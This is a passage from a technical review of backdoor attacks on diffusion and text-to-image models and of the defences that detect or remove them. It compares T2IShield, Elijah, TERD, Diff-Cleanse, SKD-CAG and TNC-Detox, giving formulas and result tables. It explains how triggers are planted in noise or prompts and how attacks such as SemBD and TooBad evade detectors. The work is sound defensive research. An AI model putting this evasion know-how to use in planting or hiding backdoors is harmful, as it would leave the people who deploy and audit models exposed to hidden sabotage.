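An AUC of 5.5% means that triggered prompts nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. IBA therefore leaves a trace in the attention maps, but in the opposite direction from the one T2IShield flags. Reversing the rule would have raised the AUC to 94.5%, but a defender would have no way of knowing to do this. SET avoids the problem by flagging unusual responses in either direction. Its AUC on IBA was 92.9%, so it ranked the prompts well, but its accuracy was only 64.9% because the cutoff it had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

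SemBD, whose trigger is the meaning of a whole scene, was harder still for the older detectors to catch. Chen and colleagues report that the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I fell to between 2% and 25.8%. NaviT2I's threshold is expected to flag roughly 11.5% of clean prompts, so much of that range is no better than its false-alarm rate.

SemBD's design explains why. The cat, the butterfly, the chase and the garden all contribute to the trigger, so blanking out one word may not produce an outlier. The target also has several objects instead of one, which spreads attention across the prompt and keeps the maps from becoming alike. Chen and colleagues designed the attack to evade these defences, so they had an interest in showing that it did.

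Zhai and colleagues had tried a related attack, planting a backdoor in the denoiser with a style of writing as its trigger, but it worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and went off on 16.3% of clean ones. They suggested that a U-Net might be poor at picking up such features through cross-attention. SemBD had a 100% success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has a U-Net, so the one failed attempt was not a reliable sign of safety.

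T2IShield and DAA also had low F1 scores on Hydra with prompts from LAION and COCO. The F1 score combines the share of triggers that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a low score means that the detector misses many triggers, raises many false alarms or both. Hydra's triggers include a rare word, so these detectors can also fail on triggers that don't rely on a hidden meaning or sentence structure.

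SemBD also kept a success rate above 90% through fine-tuning, so a user who fine-tuned the model and then screened prompts with one of the three older detectors would probably still be exposed. SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL might do better, but the papers that introduced them did not test them against SemBD.

### Screening a model after further training

None of the four comparisons reports a main experiment that fine-tunes a backdoored model before screening it. This is a notable gap in *Backdoor Sentinel*, because Wang and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes the model before an auditor examines it, but in their experiments they screen the model as the attacker left it.

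Fine-tuning can make the thresholds unreliable because they are based on one model's behaviour on clean prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jump between noise predictions at some step averages 0.010 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.002. With a multiplier of 2.5 on the standard deviation, the threshold is 0.015. If fine-tuning raises the average to 0.014 and leaves the spread unchanged, about 31% of clean prompts will exceed the old threshold at that step alone, assuming a normal distribution. If fine-tuning instead lowers the average to 0.006, a trigger that produces a jump of 0.012 will stay below the old threshold, even though that jump is three standard deviations above the new average.

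TNC-Detect is also sensitive to guidance, a user-adjustable setting that controls how strongly the model amplifies the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept a baseline recorded at a guidance value of 7.5 but generated images at other values, detection became much less accurate, although the backdoor still worked every time. Recording a new baseline at the matching value restored accuracy. The choice of clean prompts mattered far less. Accuracy on BadT2I was 93.8% with a baseline from MS-COCO, 94.5% with one from a collection of faces and 93.4% with one from pictures of dogs.

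These results suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a screened model should record a new baseline afterwards. For TNC-Detect, this means running 500 clean prompts through the new version, which takes little compute compared with training. The prompts must be free of the trigger, or the baseline for normal behaviour will include some of the backdoor's behaviour.

Tests on other models give some evidence that the signals themselves can carry over. On SDXL, TNC-Detect's average accuracy was 78.5%. On the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3, it reached 76.7% and 85.4% on the two versions of BadT2I, but only after Wang and colleagues changed it to compare half-finished images instead of noise predictions. NaviT2I did no better than chance there. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, it detected two versions of the text-encoder attack with 88.7% and 74.3% accuracy in Zhai and colleagues' test, and NDDL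 reached 91.2% on the same type of attack in Li and colleagues' test. The *Backdoor Sentinel* tests used a fresh backdoor in each model, so they don't show what happens to an old one as training continues.

A new baseline also can't help if further training has weakened the trigger's trace. A partly faded backdoor may cause a smaller jump in the noise predictions but still produce its target often enough to do harm. VillanDiffusion was the easiest of the five backdoors to detect, and in an earlier test it still worked on 71.25% of triggered prompts at the end of fine-tuning. It is unknown whether TNC-Detect's 96.2% accuracy would hold for a model in that state.

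## Removing triggers hidden in the starting noise

Screening leaves the backdoor in the weights, so a company has to repair the model before it is safe to pass on. If the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, a defender can often reconstruct that pattern from the model alone. Most repairs for these backdoors begin with this step, which researchers call trigger inversion.

The tests mostly use small models that take no prompt, usually DDPM, an early diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Its training images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or from CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 images of faces.

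The attacker also needs a way to get the pattern into the model's input. An outsider can't add it to the starting noise if the service generates all the noise itself. But Chou and colleagues showed that the pattern can enter through a damaged picture uploaded for the model to complete.

### How a trigger shifts the noise

Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel. To plant a backdoor, BadDiffusion trains the denoiser on a second noising process:

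$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x'_0$ is the target image and $r$ is the trigger pattern. By the last step $\bar\alpha_t$ is nearly zero, so the target vanishes, leaving only $r+\epsilon$. Triggered noise is as random as ordinary noise, but its mean is $r$ instead of zero.

The denoiser must respond to this shift to draw the target. For triggered inputs, BadDiffusion therefore trains it to predict

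$$\epsilon+k_t\,r,\qquad k_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. With the usual DDPM settings, $k_t$ is about 0.5 at the first step of generation. If a defender averages the predictions over many random draws, the $\epsilon$ part cancels and about half of $r$ is left. The defender can therefore search for a pattern that partly reappears in the average prediction when added to the noise.

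### Two early countermeasures

Chou and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack, neither of which reconstructs the trigger. One was adversarial neuron pruning, an image-classification method that disturbs a model's weights to find the neurons behind a backdoor. They used it only for detection, hoping the disturbed model would reveal the target image.

The results were unstable. In one model with 5% poisoned training data, the error between the recovered image and the true target fell from 0.062 to 0.030 over three epochs, then rose to 0.106 by the fifth as the image turned black. A defender who didn't know the target couldn't tell when to stop.

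*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) tried the same removal method on a different noise backdoor, using the full clean dataset. Reducing the attack success rate to below 20% also reduced classification accuracy on clean inputs to below 25%. The paper attributes this to the backdoor and normal generation being too entangled for pruning to separate them.

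The second countermeasure was clipping, which forces the pixel values of the estimated finished image into the normal range of −1 to 1 at each step of generation. In a model trained on 20% poisoned data with a hat as its target, clipping raised the error against the target from about 0.00001 to 0.109, while FID barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90.

Clipping did not always hide the target completely, however. For a target called "Corner", structural similarity (SSIM) to the target after clipping was 0.33 when 20% of the data was poisoned and 0.59 when 70% was (identical images score 1). Clipping also leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor still works for anyone who generates images without clipping. Chou and colleagues expected more advanced attacks to get around this defence.

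### Elijah

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, proposed the first method to detect and remove these backdoors by reconstructing the trigger. It looks for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\rVert$$

The first term is the average prediction for noise with the pattern added, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the pattern that should appear in that prediction. After trying values between 0 and 1, they set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for DDPM, which matches the value of $k_t$ above. The search needs no images.

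The reconstructed pattern often differs from the attacker's but still triggers the backdoor. Elijah tests whether a model is backdoored by generating 16 images from noise containing the pattern, then measuring how similar the images are to one another and how noisy they look. A backdoored model should generate the same clean-looking target each time.

The evaluation covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They included DDPM and NCSN models, which are both pixel-based, and latent diffusion models, the family Stable Diffusion belongs to. The attacks were BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Detection accuracy was 98% to 100% when the detector was trained on clean models and models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested.

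Later papers found Elijah's detector less reliable. In tests reported in *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it detected only 52% of models backdoored with BadDiffusion, and in the TrojDiff test it labelled every model as backdoored, including the clean ones. The detector they tested was trained on only five clean models and one BadDiffusion setting, so the result may reflect how much it depends on its training examples. Both papers that report lower accuracy propose competing methods.

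### One removal step, worked through

Once it has a pattern $\tau$, Elijah makes a frozen copy $\epsilon_f$ of the backdoored model and trains the original to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert+\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert+L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term matches the model's response to triggered noise to the frozen copy's response to the same noise without the trigger. The second keeps the model's response to clean noise unchanged. The third is the ordinary training loss on clean images.

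Take one pixel value inside the trigger, with invented numbers. Let $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\tau=1$. The backdoored model predicts roughly $0.3+0.5\times1=0.8$, while the frozen copy, which receives only the 0.3, predicts about 0.3. The first term therefore pulls the 0.8 down towards 0.3. In symbols, the mismatch is

$$(\epsilon+k\tau)-\epsilon=k\tau$$

and training drives it towards zero. Without a frozen reference, the model could also close the gap by raising its prediction for clean noise towards 0.8, which would damage ordinary images.

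The first two terms apply only at the first step of generation, although the pattern is still in the half-finished image at later steps. The repair must therefore carry over to later steps through the weights, which the denoiser shares across all steps, and the results suggest that it usually does.

The third term was essential. With only the first two, An and colleagues disabled the attacker's trigger in 20 updates, but their inversion method then found another pattern that still produced the target. Testing only the original trigger would have made the repair look successful. The success rates reported for the complete method also come from tests with the attacker's trigger, so they don't rule out other working patterns.

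For the third term, Elijah needs 10% of the original training data or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model. Both worked equally well in An and colleagues' comparison. In one example, the attack's success rate fell to zero within five epochs. Training on the clean data alone left it close to 100%. This is evidence that a noise trigger can survive ordinary fine-tuning, at least on data from the original training set.

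Across all the model groups, the complete method reduced the attack success rate by 96% to 100%. The images' structural similarity (SSIM) to the target fell by at least 90%, so the target had largely disappeared from them.

### TERD

Elijah relies on a fixed value of $\lambda$, but the true fraction depends on the attack. Mo and colleagues point out that it is zero for TrojDiff and that VillanDiffusion's attacker can choose it. TERD avoids the problem by comparing predictions for two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, that carry the same trigger. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the resulting inputs at step $t$,

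$$\epsilon_\theta(x_1,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_2,t)\approx(\epsilon_1+k_t r)-(\epsilon_2+k_t r)=\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$$

The term $k_t r$ cancels, so TERD can search for a pattern that satisfies this equation even though $k_t$ is unknown. A blank pattern would also satisfy it, so the loss includes a reward for larger patterns.

TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. The defender doesn't know the target image, but that image hardly affects the model's input at the noisiest steps, so TERD first runs 3,000 iterations with random noise in place of the image. It then refines its estimate of the trigger over another 1,000 iterations, using images that the model generates from that estimate in ten steps.

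On CIFAR-10, TERD's patterns were closer than Elijah's to the true triggers for all three attacks. For BadDiffusion, the distance was 20.7 for TERD and 32.9 for Elijah, or a typical error of 0.37 and 0.59 per pixel value. For TrojDiff, it was 0.08 for TERD and 0.41 for Elijah.

TERD then uses the size of the pattern to decide whether the model has a backdoor. If the trigger shifts the noise by $r_i$ at pixel value $i$ without changing its spread, the statistical distance (KL divergence) between triggered and clean noise at that value is $r_i^2/2$. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average of these distances, while a small patch raises their variance. TERD flags a model if either measure is more than three standard deviations above its mean in clean models.

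It can also check individual noise inputs. It asks whether an input $x$ is more likely under the triggered distribution than under the clean one, which, for the same kind of trigger, comes down to

$$x\cdot r>\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$$

For clean noise, the left side has mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert r\rVert$. If $\lVert r\rVert=10$, about three in ten million clean inputs cross the threshold, compared with 16% if $\lVert r\rVert=2$. The method is therefore accurate for large triggers but unreliable for very small ones.

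Mo and colleagues report 100% accuracy in detecting both backdoored models and inputs containing triggers on CIFAR-10, CelebA and CelebA-HQ. The main test used 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones for each attack. Even with no misses in 120, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Reconstructing a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. The version that learns only from clean models needed 100 of them to set its thresholds, and most people who download a model won't have that many.

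TERD detects backdoors and filters out triggered noise but does not remove the backdoor from the model, so there is no attack success rate or FID after removal to report. As with a prompt screen, the filter protects only people who keep running it.

### Diff-Cleanse

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the trigger from the finished images instead of the noise predictions. It searches for a pattern that makes the images as similar as possible, as measured by CLIP. This also works on TrojDiff backdoors that produce varied images from a target category, such as horses, instead of the same picture every time.

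Some noise patterns also make clean models generate less varied images, but these images are typically plain black or meaningless noise. Diff-Cleanse rules out such patterns by restricting the images' entropy, a measure of how much their pixel values vary. Without this restriction, average detection accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 51% and 75%. The restriction also means the method doesn't need other clean or backdoored models for comparison.

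For removal, Diff-Cleanse deletes whole channels of the denoiser, each a group of weights that detects or draws one feature. It scores channel $i$ by estimating how much the loss would change if its weights were zero:

$$I_i=\sum_k\left|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_t\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta_{ik}}\right|$$

One defence scores each channel twice, once with clean noise and once with triggered noise, then removes the 1% to 2% of channels whose triggered score exceeds their clean score by the most. Deleting individual weights instead often failed because the backdoor tended to return during the fine-tuning that followed.

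Pruning takes about a minute. The pruned model then trains for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 images generated by the backdoored model. A second loss term, added to the usual one, keeps its predictions for noised clean images close to those of the model before pruning. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, FID rose by 3.96 points with this term and by 5.81 without it.

In experiments covering 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, Diff-Cleanse cut attack success rates by 78 to 100 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues say the backdoors were completely removed, so the smaller reductions probably reflect lower starting rates. A general pruning method that deleted the channels least useful for clean images also removed the backdoors, but it had to delete 5% to 13% of the channels. It raised FID by 4.4 to 8.5 points, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 for Diff-Cleanse.

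Generated images can still resemble the target when the measured success rate is zero. When the target is a fixed image, Jiang and colleagues count a hit only if the mean squared error is below 0.001. By that standard, the clipped "Corner" images would all count as failures if their errors were near the average of 0.027, even though their SSIM with the target was 0.59. Jiang and colleagues don't report SSIM in their main results, so a faint version of the target could go uncounted.

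### What the repairs cost

To measure how much a defence harms image quality, An and colleagues give the change in FID as a fraction of its value before the repair, while Jiang and colleagues give it in points.

| | Clipping | Elijah | TERD | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test models | DDPM | DDPM, NCSN, latent diffusion | DDPM, EDM, latent diffusion | DDPM, NCSN, latent diffusion |
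| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ | CIFAR-10, CelebA, CelebA-HQ | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, CelebA-HQ |
| ASR after the defence | not measured | down 96% to 100% | detection only | down 78 to 100 points |
| FID after the defence | 8.89 to 8.90 in one case | 31% lower to 17% higher | – | 2.8 to 4.1 points higher |
| Clean images needed | none | 10% of the training set, or generated images | none | 3,000 to 6,000 generated images |
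| Computing | none beyond generation | five epochs in one example | 11 to 24 minutes to find the trigger | one minute to prune, then 40 epochs |

Elijah's average FID increase of 3% understates how much the repair usually reduced image quality. FID improved by 31% for one group of latent diffusion models but rose by an average of about 9% across the other six groups. An and colleagues also calculated each FID from only 2,048 images. Small samples inflate the score both before and after the repair, which makes any percentage increase look smaller.

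For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, Elijah left FID unchanged on average, while Diff-Cleanse raised it by 3.5 points. In the original BadDiffusion tests, models with 10% to 30% poisoned data had FIDs of about 7 to 15, so 3.5 points would be an increase of roughly a quarter to a half. The models and image samples differ, but Diff-Cleanse seems to harm image quality more here, perhaps because deleting channels is more drastic than adjusting their weights. The choice between them also depends on whether the inversion succeeds. Jiang and colleagues found that most of Elijah's reconstructed patterns failed to activate VillanDiffusion backdoors, whereas the pruning in their own method, Diff-Cleanse, worked even with a weak pattern.

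### Better inversion and harder triggers

*PureDiffusion* (2024) looks for the trigger over several denoising steps. It first estimates how far the backdoor shifts the noise at each step, then learns the pattern that best explains all the shifts together. A pattern that fits one step by accident is less likely to fit many, so using several steps should make the reconstructed trigger more reliable.

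A later paper on the same method, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), reports much better detection than earlier defences, especially for difficult triggers and models trained with little poisoned data. In both papers, the reconstructed patterns could activate a backdoor better than the attacker's own, so the technique can also help attackers. Their main contribution to defence is inversion and detection, not a new way to repair the weights.

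Attackers have designed triggers that are harder to reconstruct. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on clean data, neuron pruning, clipping and Elijah all failed against its attack.

*TooBad* (2026) reports that its attack strongly resists defences that reconstruct a trigger and then examine it. The attack limits how visible and how widespread the trigger pattern can be. Versions without these limits became detectable, and the limit on visibility mattered most. The paper also reports that the attack, using between 0.2% and 5% poisoned data, produced better image quality and a closer match to the target than the attacks it was compared with.

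These results weaken an argument that Mo and colleagues made for TERD. When they scaled existing triggers down to a tenth of their strength, detection got worse in some cases, but so did the model's ordinary images, because clean and triggered noise overlapped too much. They took this as evidence that an attacker couldn't evade TERD without revealing the backdoor through worse images. TooBad, however, seems to combine a hard-to-detect trigger with good images. Mo and colleagues also didn't test poison rates below 2%, because they believed attacks would fail there, so TERD's perfect scores are weak evidence of how well it detects attacks of this kind.

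### Why these methods don't transfer to prompts

Mo and colleagues exclude prompt triggers because, they argue, people can easily deal with them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the model by hand. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest checking the encoder or the generated images. But checking the encoder would not expose BadT2I or EvilEdit, which don't alter it, and a person can easily miss an invisible character in a prompt.

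A prompt trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, with an average of zero, so Elijah and TERD have no shift to find. The trigger reaches the denoiser as prompt vectors, which differ in shape and meaning from the noise values the denoiser predicts. A defender therefore can't expect a fixed fraction of the trigger to reappear in the prediction.

Searching for a trigger is also harder in a prompt than in the starting noise. An optimiser can improve a noise pattern gradually through tiny changes, but a prompt consists of separate tokens. A defender could search among the continuous vectors that represent tokens, but the best vector might not correspond to any text a user could type.

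Elijah and Diff-Cleanse look for a warning sign that is also normal behaviour in a text-to-image model. One pattern that makes every image show a hat is suspicious in a model without prompts, but a text-to-image model should draw hats whenever the prompt asks for them. A search for identical images would also, like UFID, tend to miss triggers that change only part of the picture.

Elijah's removal step is easier to adapt to triggers in the prompt than its search step. A defender who already knows the trigger can train the model to treat a prompt containing the trigger like the same prompt without it.

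## Removing triggers hidden in the prompt, and the cost in image quality

Methods for removing prompt triggers differ mainly in what the defender needs. Some require the exact trigger, some search for it inside a suspicious prompt, and one requires only the suspicious prompt and a clean model for comparison. The damage to ordinary images ranges from almost none to severe, and depends as much on the trigger as on the method.

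### Training with a known trigger

A backdoored model still generates correct images from clean prompts, so a defender who knows the trigger can use its output on those prompts as the training target. *Sealing The Backdoor* does this with a method called self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance (SKD-CAG). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. Here both start as copies of the same backdoored model. The teacher gets a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added. Training changes only the student's denoiser and requires neither the original training data nor a clean model.

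The loss has two terms:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\mathrm{MSE}\left(P^{\text{teacher}},P^{\text{student}}\right),\qquad L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{MSE}\left(M_n^{\text{teacher}},M_n^{\text{student}}\right)$$

$P$ is the predicted noise, $M_n$ is the cross-attention map of token $n$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The first term pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's, much as Elijah does for noise triggers. The second term keeps each word connected to the same part of the image, so the castle stays where it was.

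The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. The researchers tried three substitutes: a map of random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention across the image; a black map, which reduces its attention to nothing; and the map of a random word put in the trigger's place.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch and one that turns the image black and white. People judged whether the patch or style still appeared in images from 100 prompts containing the trigger. They scored image quality with CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to estimate how good a picture looks.

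| Method | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA, patch model | Style removed | CLIP-IQA, style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Fine-tuning on the original images with triggered captions | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| First loss term only (SKD) | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, random-noise map | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
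| SKD-CAG, black map | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random word's map | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

The best variants removed the patch from every image and the style from 93% of them. With only 100 prompts, however, a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the gaps between 97%, 98% and 100%, or between 90% and 93% on the style, could be chance. These rates therefore don't establish that the attention term improves removal. Its clearer benefit is that the repaired model produces nearly the same image as before the attack, whereas the first term alone removes the patch but changes the rest of the image considerably.

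The attention term does not work alone. In a test on 50 prompts, the removal rate was 97% with $\alpha=0.3$, 100% with 0.5 and 90% with 0.7, but zero with $\alpha=1$, which leaves out the noise predictions. This is probably because attention maps only determine where a token affects the image. The value vectors and later layers determine what the token adds there, and a model can correct the maps without correcting those.

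The concept-erasure baseline, ESD, was used to erase the trigger, whereas the earlier experiments erased the name of the backdoor target. Too little training does not fully explain ESD's poor result, since it removed the patch from 9% of images after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600. ESD pushes the model away from whatever the trigger adds, but not towards any particular image. SKD-CAG trains the model towards a specific output and needed only 75 epochs.

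Zhai and colleagues erased their patch by fine-tuning on other pictures with the trigger added to the captions, so a defender may not need the original images. *Sealing The Backdoor* dismisses fine-tuning with triggered captions as impractical because defenders seldom have those images, but the method is simple and deserves a direct comparison with SKD-CAG.

### What if the trigger is only partly known?

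The researchers also repaired a model whose trigger was the phrase "New Trigger", as if they knew only one of the two words. Training with "New" removed the patch in 99% of cases, and training with "Trigger" removed it in 95%. Image quality, measured by CLIP-IQA, was 0.7045 with "New" and 0.6961 with "Trigger", both slightly higher than with the full phrase.

This result is encouraging but a little puzzling. If "New" alone did not activate the backdoor, the student and teacher would already make almost the same noise predictions, and the first loss term would have little to correct. Perhaps each word partly activated the backdoor, or changing the word's attention map was enough to disrupt the phrase. Zhai and colleagues found that fragments of a phrase could set off their patch until they trained the model to ignore them. An attacker who does the same might make knowing part of the trigger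 much less useful to a defender. One word also reveals more about a two-word trigger than about a long sentence.

SKD-CAG also assumes that deleting the trigger leaves the user's request intact. This is true when the trigger is an invisible character. Deleting "beautiful" from EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful dog" still leaves a usable prompt for a dog, though the repaired model might then ignore the adjective. SemBD's trigger is the whole scene, so deleting it removes the entire request.

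Backdoors in the text encoder are different. If the encoder turns a triggered prompt into the vectors for Rick Astley, the denoiser can't distinguish it from an ordinary request for Rick Astley. Training the denoiser to draw boats instead would also spoil the images for ordinary requests, so the repair would have to change the encoder. *Sealing The Backdoor* tested neither case, nor BadT2I's object swaps.

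### Correcting the image instead of the model

*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as SKD-CAG, describes another method for known triggers. Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU) is meant to correct only the part of the image that the trigger changed. It separately averages the denoiser's outputs for triggered and clean images, then subtracts one average from the other. For a patch backdoor, the difference is concentrated in one corner.

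SAU uses this difference to build two masks, $m_1$ for the strongly affected area and $m_2$ for a wider area around it. It then combines the triggered latent $h_p$ with the clean latent $h_c$:

$$h=h_p(1-m_1)(1-m_2)+\alpha\,h_c\,m_1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_2$$

The triggered image stays unchanged where both masks are near zero, and the clean version replaces it where they are large. A final blur softens the edges.

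SAU removed the patch from every one of more than 100 test images, with a CLIP-IQA score of 0.7023. It was less effective against the black-and-white style, which affects the entire image and so can't be isolated to a particular region with masks. Jha and colleagues describe that result as partial mitigation and give no removal rate, so their reported 100% removal rate applies only to the patch.

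It is doubtful whether this counts as removal. The paper calls the method unlearning but gives no loss or formula for updating the weights. The formula above corrects an image during generation, so a checkpoint passed on to someone else would still contain the backdoor. The formula also uses the clean latent, which comes from running the prompt without the trigger. Anyone who can do that already has the clean image and could delete the trigger from the prompt.

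### Searching a suspicious prompt for the trigger

Often the defender has a prompt that a detector has flagged but doesn't know the trigger. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. It generates an image from each half and uses CLIP or DINOv2 to compare that image with the one from the full prompt. The half with the trigger should still produce the backdoor target, so the method keeps that half and cuts it again.

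Suppose a flagged prompt has eight tokens and the sixth is the trigger. The first four tokens give an unrelated picture, but the last four reproduce the target picture. Tokens five and six also reproduce it together, but tested separately, only token six does. The search finds the trigger with five extra images, whereas testing one token at a time could take eight. If neither half of a prompt reproduces the picture, the search treats the prompt as a false alarm.

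The search achieved an F1 score of 86.4% in tests on VillanDiffusion and the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues. Both attacks can replace the entire image, which suits the method. With a BadT2I patch, each half of the prompt would produce a different scene, and the shared patch in the corner might not make the images similar enough to pass the threshold. The search could then discard a real trigger as a false alarm. The same could happen if the search split a trigger sentence in two. NDDL's word-by-word replacement, which worked well against sentence triggers, might be a better first step in such cases.

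Once T2IShield has found the trigger, it edits the model to erase the trigger as a concept. Methods for doing this include UCE and ReFACT, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a low-rank update to the CLIP text encoder. ReFACT changes the vectors that the trigger produces, whereas UCE changes what the denoiser does with those vectors.

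Wang and colleagues report that T2IShield disabled 99% of triggered prompts. That figure applies only once the search has found the right trigger, so it overstates how well the whole procedure works on an unknown backdoor.

### Repairing a model from one suspicious prompt

TNC-Detox, the repair stage that follows TNC-Detect, skips the search. The defender needs one flagged prompt, the steps at which TNC-Detect found jumps in the noise predictions, and a reference model that handles the prompt normally. The reference model doesn't have to be free of every backdoor, and the defender can check a few of its images by eye.

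In *Backdoor Sentinel*, a language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt. Each must contain the original word for word, so it keeps the trigger even though nobody has identified it. The reference model and the backdoored model then each generate an image for every version.

During repair, the program adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images, giving $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$, and trains the backdoored model to minimise

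$$L=\left\lVert\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\cos\left(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c)\right)$$

where $c$ is the prompt with the trigger and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first term is ordinary training on the reference images, which teaches the model what the triggered prompt should produce. The second pushes apart its noise predictions for the two images.

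A model that denoised both images perfectly would predict the same noise for each, and the cosine would be 1. Because the first term keeps the prediction for the reference image close to the true noise, the easiest way to lower the cosine is to predict the wrong noise for the poisoned image. The second term therefore makes the model worse at completing the attacker's picture when the trigger is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can harm image quality, and they limit the damage by training only on a range of steps around the jumps. They used the first 20% of generation for BadT2I, and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor.

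Without the second term, the average attack success rate after repair was 39.2%, compared with 1.5% for the complete method. The repair takes 50 training steps, or about three minutes on one A100.

Limiting training to certain generation steps also helped preserve image quality. On the BadT2I backdoor with a sentence trigger, Wang and colleagues compared TNC-Detox with a version that trains on every generation step. After 50 training steps, that version had reduced the backdoor's success rate to 41.8%, with an FID on clean prompts of 44.73. The success rate fell to 5.2% after 100 training steps (FID 46.96) and 0.3% after 200 (FID 50.62). TNC-Detox reached zero with an FID of 46.62. Both methods reduce image quality, but TNC-Detox achieves about the same removal with an FID about four points lower.

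### Three repairs on the same backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested UCE, ReFACT and TNC-Detox on the same backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each cell below gives the ASR, from 0 to 1, followed by the FID on clean prompts, measured against a clean reference model.

| Backdoor | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one invisible character | 1.000 / 39.27 | 0.005 / 39.39 | 0.008 / 128.50 | 0.000 / 43.52 |
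| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 / 41.19 | 0.745 / 41.18 | 0.001 / 46.67 | 0.000 / 46.62 |
| EvilEdit, dog to zebra | 0.468 / 36.28 | 0.373 / 36.76 | 0.006 / 112.40 | 0.040 / 44.36 |
| Personalisation, dog to toy | 0.929 / 54.80 | 0.817 / 54.75 | 0.914 / 73.27 | 0.020 / 35.11 |
| Average | 0.849 / 42.89 | 0.485 / 43.02 | 0.232 / 90.21 | 0.015 / 42.40 |

The trade-off was worst with UCE, which cut the success rate of the invisible-character trigger from 1.000 to 0.008 but more than tripled the FID. ReFACT almost never harmed ordinary images, but on average it left the backdoor working nearly half the time.

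The results depend on the trigger more than the averages show. ReFACT removed the invisible-character trigger almost completely and raised the FID by only 0.12 points, preserving image quality better than TNC-Detox did. UCE did about as well as TNC-Detox on the sentence trigger. A defender who could choose the right editing method for each of these two triggers would have little need for TNC-Detox, but would first have to find the trigger and then test both edits.

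EvilEdit's backdoor worked less than half the time even before any defence, so a low success rate in its row doesn't necessarily mean that a defence removed much of it. ReFACT cut EvilEdit's success by only about a fifth, to 0.373, and the sentence's by a quarter, to 0.745.

TNC-Detox worsened the FID of clean images (lower is better) by 4 to 8 points on three of the four backdoors. On the fourth, the personalisation backdoor, the FID fell by almost 20 points, which brought the average down slightly, from 42.89 to 42.40. The measure also favours TNC-Detox, because the method trains on images from a clean Stable Diffusion v1.4 and is then scored on how closely its output resembles a clean model's.

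UCE and ReFACT were also at a disadvantage because they depend on finding the trigger, which TNC-Detox doesn't need to do. The results don show whether an edit failed because it was done badly or because it targeted the wrong words. Either could explain why UCE barely reduced the personalisation backdoor's success rate, from 0.929 to 0.914. DreamBooth may also have spread the backdoor through weights that UCE doesn't change.

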